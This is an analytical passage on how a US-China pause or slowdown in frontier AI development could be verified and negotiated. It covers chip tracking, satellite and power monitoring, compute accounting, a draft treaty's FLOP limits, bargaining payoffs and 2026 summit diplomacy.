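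Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most technical verification methods still need years of research. They remain hopeful because physical access can often replace the missing technology.

| Method | What it observes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Who made, owns and holds each chip | Possible with existing records and inspections, but weak for chips already sold |
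| Satellite images and power records | Unusual cooling equipment and steady electricity use | In use, but reliable only for large sites |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site holds and whether any leave | Available at once, if the host country agrees |
| Devices attached to existing chips | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | One design might take under two years to develop and test |
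| Security features inside chips | A signed record of what each chip computed | Two to five years for versions that could resist a state |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | What people know about secret work | Available now, with unknown reliability |

The estimates of when the hardware will be ready date from 2024 and 2025, so some of the work may be further along now. But if AI able to replace human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, most of the hardware would come too late. A pause that began soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors, intelligence agencies and switched-off chips.

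### Finding the chips

Verification usually starts with chips because few factories can make them, and running thousands of them together takes a building and a large power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for checking AI agreements. They think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, since TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and only three companies make most of the necessary memory. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. China's growing chip industry makes verification harder, because American inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

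Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Smuggled chips in China would be among the hardest to trace, since their owners already have reason to hide them.

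Satellites can find large sites without the host country's help. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on its small building. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a shipping container. Power records have similar limits. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much, and inspectors would need the local electricity company to cooperate.

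These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

A hidden site could do more research than its share of the compute suggests. Suppose a Chinese company normally does research with 300,000 H100-equivalents, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures roughly imply. A secret site with 100,000 would work at 58% of the company's normal speed and erase a five-month lead in under nine months. If the United States needed four months to respond, it would have less than five months to find the site. A site with 10,000 would work at 18% of normal speed and need 27 months. The square-root rule may overstate what small sites could do, because they would struggle to train the largest models, but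 the larger site would seriously threaten an agreement.

### Checking what the chips compute

Knowing where a data centre is does not reveal what its chips are doing. A pause would let companies keep serving customers, and they can use the same chips to train a new model. Researchers have proposed a form of accounting to tell the difference:

1. The owner declares every large job its chips ran, with the code, the data and saved versions of any model it trained.
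2. Inspectors choose random parts of those jobs and run them again on separate computers that both countries have secured, to see whether the results match.
3. Sensors measure the chips' power use, or devices record some of the data passing between them, to show how much work the chips did in total.
4. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of that work, too little computing time remains for a large secret training run.

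The sensors have a margin of error, so a small violation could go undetected. Baker and colleagues think this approach suits the early years of an agreement, when dangerous training still takes a lot of compute.

Chips could instead keep their own signed records, which would be more precise. But companies have often failed to make such features secure. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Each country would also have to trust chips that the other had designed or made. If existing chips turned out to be too insecure, they might have to be replaced. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion, and the world now has roughly five times as much AI compute as those chips provide. Attaching devices to existing chips would avoid replacing them, but accurate measurements might require one device per chip, or millions in all.

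Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that needs only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would let chips exchange data quickly within a group of, for example, 128, but only very slowly between groups. Companies could still use the chips to answer customers' questions, but could not efficiently train a large model across many groups. Inspectors would not need to see any code. If this left too much doubt, the owners could switch the chips off while inspectors confirmed that they stayed off. That would be expensive for the companies, but it does not depend on unproven technology.

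Inspectors could also learn secrets, such as an American company's training methods, that could help China catch up once the pause ended. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning declared work in a building that both countries guard. The inspecting country would provide and secure the computers, while the inspected country would control what left the building, allowing out little more than a "pass" or "fail". This is plausible in principle, but military and intelligence agencies may still refuse to let a rival near their data centres.

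### Watching the people

Secret projects need staff, some of whom might talk. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for an early version of Gemini. An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, reward those who report violations, and offer them asylum. Intelligence agencies could also look for evidence of violations without the other government's permission.

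These methods also help against attempts to defeat the technical checks, since tampering with thousands of chips would take many people. But a government could limit a secret project to a small, closely watched group, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the research.

Evaluators inside companies could notice things satellites cannot, such as a research team that has stopped reporting its work. The United States already places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Amodei wants evaluators at every frontier company, but they would not by themselves reassure Beijing unless it trusted them. Even METR, which examined Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could not publish most of its best evidence. A foreign government's inspectors would probably face more resistance.

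### What would a treaty require?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* turns these methods into a draft treaty. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it in 2025. The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Any other country could join the treaty. Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out.

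The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored sites |

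These limits are strict: DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, used about three times the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. The drafters chose 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because a cluster that size would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach it in about 28 hours, so the limit works only if inspectors find nearly every large cluster. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which would take more than three years with 10,000 H100s but about four months with 100,000.

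Members would have 120 days to register their clusters and move them into monitored sites. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each monitored training run in writing. The draft would also ban or control research on more capable general-purpose AI, on training with less compute or across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. It would allow specialised work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

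If a country suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to treat the refusal as evidence of cheating, without knowing what was at the site.

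A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions, though either founding member could veto these measures too. As a last resort, the draft allows any member to sabotage or seize another country's AI hardware, or destroy it by military force. Members promise not to retaliate against such an attack if it is necessary and proportionate, but that promise would be hard to rely on between two nuclear powers.

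A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. This requirement is meant to stop a country from using the treaty to build up its chip industry and then leaving. If a powerful country refused to comply, the others would again have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and racing.

The drafters considered destroying existing chips, which could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more because a cheating country would have to rebuild the industry. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Their plan therefore relies much more on fast detection.

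### Why compute limits weaken

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The drafters use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. Training below that level needs no approval. If AI doubled the pace of improvement, the same drop would take about two years.

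Hidden projects would also shrink. At the 2024 rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. By then, its building would no longer stand out from above. More efficient chips would shorten these times. This is why the draft restricts research, and why Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They think it would mainly give people time to understand new AI and prepare defences.

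Research is much harder to observe than training. A large training run leaves traces in buildings, power use and chip records, while a few researchers can develop a better algorithm with ordinary computers. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. This monitoring might stop a large research programme, but it would be less effective against a small state laboratory whose staff had never worked for a well-known company.

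AI systems can now do some of this research themselves. In 2025, the drafters wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence just by running. METR's finding that AI is responsible for most of the recent speedup at Anthropic suggests this is no longer true. Inspectors would therefore have to check what companies use their existing models for, as well as whether they train new ones. The drafters warn that this monitoring would be more expensive and might become impossible as models improve. The strictest option is to switch off much of the compute, which would make a pause far more costly.

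### Checking a slower pace

A full stop is easier to check than mutual pacing. If all large training runs are banned, inspectors only have to establish that none is happening, and they can restrict connections between chips to prevent one. Under pacing, companies keep training new models, so inspectors have to judge whether the companies are doing too much.

To check a 15% cap on capability research, for example, each side would have to tell the other's capability research apart from safety research that uses the same chips and often similar code. To check a waiting period, each side would have to confirm that nobody used a new model for research before the wait ended. A limit on capability itself would depend on tests for dangerous abilities, and those tests are still unreliable.

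Small violations of a pacing agreement would do less damage. Suppose China secretly used 20% of its compute for capability research instead of the agreed 15%. Under the square-root rule, in which research speed grows with the square root of compute, its research would go about 15% faster. If both countries had agreed to run at half speed, China would still need more than five years to close a five-month American lead. Inspectors could therefore miss the violation for a long time without much harm.

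A sudden breakout would be more dangerous under pacing than under a full stop. A country that had stopped completely would have to reassemble its research teams and restart its training runs, while one that had only slowed down could return to full speed almost at once. The progress it was allowed to make while pacing would also have brought it closer to a dangerous capability. Mutual pacing can work with less exact accounting than a full stop, but each government would need to be ready to respond within weeks.

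## Would Washington and Beijing agree to a joint slowdown?

A joint slowdown looks unlikely soon. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for serious incidents, but neither has offered to develop AI more slowly. They could still decide they prefer a deal to a race, depending on how dangerous they think AI is and how the terms would affect the American lead.

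### What each country would gain and give up

A freeze would help China by stopping the United States from pulling further ahead or reaching superintelligence first. But it would also keep China in second place, and Chinese leaders might suspect that this was its purpose.

Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, met a similar suspicion in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), he recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. A single remark by an unnamed person is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but it suggests why US-Soviet arms control, which Americans often cite as a model, may appeal less to the weaker country.

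A freeze would protect the United States' lead, but it would also give up the chance to extend that lead or win outright. The more confident American leaders are of winning, the less a freeze would appeal to them.

The payoffs from the earlier example (−100 for losing control of AI, 50 for dominating and −50 for being dominated) show how much room this leaves for a deal. Suppose now that the United States would have a three-in-four chance of winning if both countries raced and kept control of AI. A deal prevents either country from dominating, but it may leave the United States somewhat ahead, a lead worth s to the United States and −s to China.

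| Risk of losing control, per project | American average from racing | Chinese average from racing | Deals that both prefer to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.5 | −26.5 | s between 22.5 and 26.5 |
| 10% | 1 | −39 | s between 1 and 39 |
| 40% | −55 | −73 | Any s from −50 to 50 |

The range of deals that both countries would accept widens as the risk rises. At a 1% risk, a deal would have to give the United States about half the value of dominating China, and even then both countries would gain very little from it. At 10%, many terms would suit both. At 40%, each would rather accept the other's dominance than race. A larger American lead shifts the range of acceptable deals in America's favour without narrowing it.

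The example assumes that both governments agree on each side's chances of winning. If China put its chances at 50% while the United States still put its own at 75%, no deal would suit both at a 1% risk, but at a 10% risk they could agree on any s between 1 and 19. Overconfidence is therefore most likely to prevent a deal when the danger seems small. The example also assumes that both countries would keep the deal, which depends on how well each could verify the other's compliance.

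A deal also wouldn't have to keep China in second place permanently. Suppose the United States slowed to 50% of its normal speed and China to 60%. A five-month American lead would then shrink by a tenth of a month each month, so China would catch up in a little over four years.

### Should Washington threaten to hold China back?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think Washington will have to put pressure on Beijing. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that makes it permanently second. They want the United States to be ready to throttle China's AI progress, and to give up that threat in exchange for mutual pacing. They had already called international collaboration the rational American response to Chinese advances in March 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. That earlier paper, *DeepSeek Points Toward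 U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, did not include the penalty for refusing that they now propose.

The United States could slow China's AI progress by tightening its limits on chips, rented compute or distillation. Suppose this would halve China's speed. If China refused a deal and the United States kept going at its normal speed, a five-month American lead would grow to 17 months in two years. If both countries instead agreed to run at half speed, the lead would stay at five months. China would advance at half speed either way, so it would gain an American slowdown from the deal. The United States would give up 12 months of extra lead, but its developers would have two years instead of one to make the same systems safe.

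The United States would achieve little by threatening to withhold chips that China is hardly ordering. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been a "paucity of orders" for it as China tried to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

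Rented compute gives Washington more leverage, since it made up more than a third of the compute ChinaTalk counted. But the Commerce Department restricted it on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, apparently without asking for a slowdown in return. Washington can no longer threaten to impose the restriction, though it could offer to lift it.

China would also have to believe that the pressure would end if it agreed. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes American technology controls as standing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and considers a middle course more likely than either. Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, Washington would have to enforce the controls strictly enough to slow China down and still be willing to relax them for a deal.

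The threat could also backfire. Chinese officials already treated Amodei's proposal as containment, and an explicit threat would seem to prove them right. Beijing could spend even more on its own chip industry, or restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. If it expected Washington to cripple its AI industry, it might also act over Taiwan first.

If the United States relaxed its chip controls to secure a deal and China left a few years later, China would have more compute to race with. The United States could reduce this risk by allowing new chips only in data centres that both countries monitor, or by offering something other than chips. The two governments are already discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. These cuts would not help China train models, but they are probably far too small to persuade Chinese leaders to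 slow down a technology they care so much about.

Under Amodei's plan, Washington would keep the export controls as insurance while seeking coordination. China would have less reason to agree, because the controls would still hold it back after it slowed down. The plan could work if Chinese leaders want a slowdown for their own safety. Otherwise, Washington would need to offer or threaten something more, as Goldstein and Salib propose.

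### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two countries had reached one small agreement on AI before Trump returned to office. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Bessent and Chinese officials discussed AI again on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

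That summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says its next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says the exchange would take place in November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about systems far beyond human ability.

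Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel or what each government would have to tell the other. Some people nonetheless compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News saw no major breakthrough in the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

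Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He also announced a voluntary accord to address concerns about AI, signed by the leaders of six major American technology companies. The accord fits his general preference for letting companies restrain themselves, but it doesn't bind Chinese companies, and its signatories can leave.

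On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, set out possible subjects for the November dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A slower pace of development was not among them. The piece cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said time had been too short to settle details in September. It suggested that the governments agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what happens to a country that fails to do so. It also called for more countries to have a say in AI governance.

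Agreeing on those definitions would still help with a later slowdown, because a shared scale for incidents would make it harder for either government to deny that someone had crossed a red line.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. On 8 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning would not say when it would first meet or whether senior officials would attend. She referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them.

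Two weeks later, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next exchange as due that month, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Officials may have met quietly in the last days of November, or the governments may have counted Shenzhen as the exchange. Neither government is known to have announced results from a separate session. By contrast, China's commerce ministry publicly confirmed the first meeting of the Board of Trade that the two countries set up after their May summit, held by video on 13 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

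Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed and would not allow strong regulation meant to control and suppress AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's security risks and repeats that AI must always remain under human control.

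The most specific result was an agreement, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. If both governments keep to this, it goes well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it limits how armies use AI and leaves companies free to build more capable models. In one interview, Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

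Nothing the two governments have agreed so far has required either to delay a model, give up compute or let the other inspect a data centre. Their record is good evidence that they want to avoid misunderstandings and accidents, but only weak evidence about whether they would slow down. The lack of a slowdown agreement doesn't mean Beijing has refused one, because Washington has not publicly offered China a mutual slowdown with definite terms. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss a mutual slowdown.

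Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, their fourth meeting of the year. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could strain the relationship.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement among countries that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

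The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Xi already uses similar language about human control. Trump may be harder to persuade. He told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The compact's announced subjects don't include a limit on the pace of development. Independent checks could help enforce such a limit later, but the AI Futures Project expects AI able to replace human researchers to arrive in 2027. If it does, the compact might come too late to affect how companies first use it.

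### Could they cooperate on safety without slowing down?

Some experts think the two countries should not try to slow down together. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race*, Zhang and Du (2026) describe the two governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and say companies face the same problem when deciding whether to report accidents. A company that admits a failure helps others avoid it, but suffers the consequences alone and may show attackers where it is vulnerable.

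Zhang and Du argue that narrower cooperation is still possible. Both countries have an interest in containing a cyberattack by AI agents before it spreads through third countries and widely used software, and the United States would not have to trust China, share its best models or slow down to benefit. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks would also give Washington insight into Chinese progress and weaknesses. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy proposes that the two countries begin by exchanging information about risks and ways to reduce them, without expecting an agreement at this stage.

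The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is more sceptical. It sees little willingness in Beijing to make or keep strong commitments on AI safety, and recommends a targeted dialogue combined with maximum pressure. But this objection is much weaker against information-sharing than against a slowdown, because a country can benefit from a warning about an escaped AI system even if it doubts that its rival would keep a treaty.

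Cooperation of this kind could prevent some disasters, but it would not give researchers more time to learn how to align superintelligence. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, and might be no use if an AI system had already escaped everyone's control. Better tests could reveal that a model was dangerous, but that would help only if the developer then stopped. People who think loss of control is unlikely might consider these measures sufficient, while those who think it is likely would value them mainly as preparation for a slowdown.

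### What would have to change?

Shortly before the September summit, the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, advised readers not to expect Trump and Xi to slow AI, but not to rule it out either (*Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). The first half of that advice has held up better since then, as two summits have produced no limit on AI development.

Leicht and Singer at the Carnegie Endowment write that the United States would have to settle a lot at home before it could offer China a slowdown. According to Leicht, companies would first have to agree on a suitable pace, which they could define by a model's abilities, by research compute, or by how they divide resources between new and existing models. They would then need a way to check each other. Finally, the government would have to remove legal obstacles, turn the agreement into law so that no company could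 defect, and extend it abroad. When Leicht and Singer wrote in September, Trump was not interested and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

These steps need not happen in that order. American and Chinese officials could negotiate a common standard before Congress passed one, and Beijing's agreement would answer the main objection in Washington. But Chinese negotiators have little reason to make concessions while the American president rejects the idea and American companies disagree about what to limit.

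Singer thinks Beijing's hostility to pacing reflects its rivalry with Washington and may not be permanent. He thinks it could change as Chinese companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the bargaining example, a rise in perceived risk from 1% to 10% gives an almost impossible deal plenty of room for compromise. But both governments would have to raise their estimates of the risk, and a Chinese company that found such evidence might keep it secret. American leaders could learn of it through the incident channel if the two governments agree that companies' alarming test results count as incidents.
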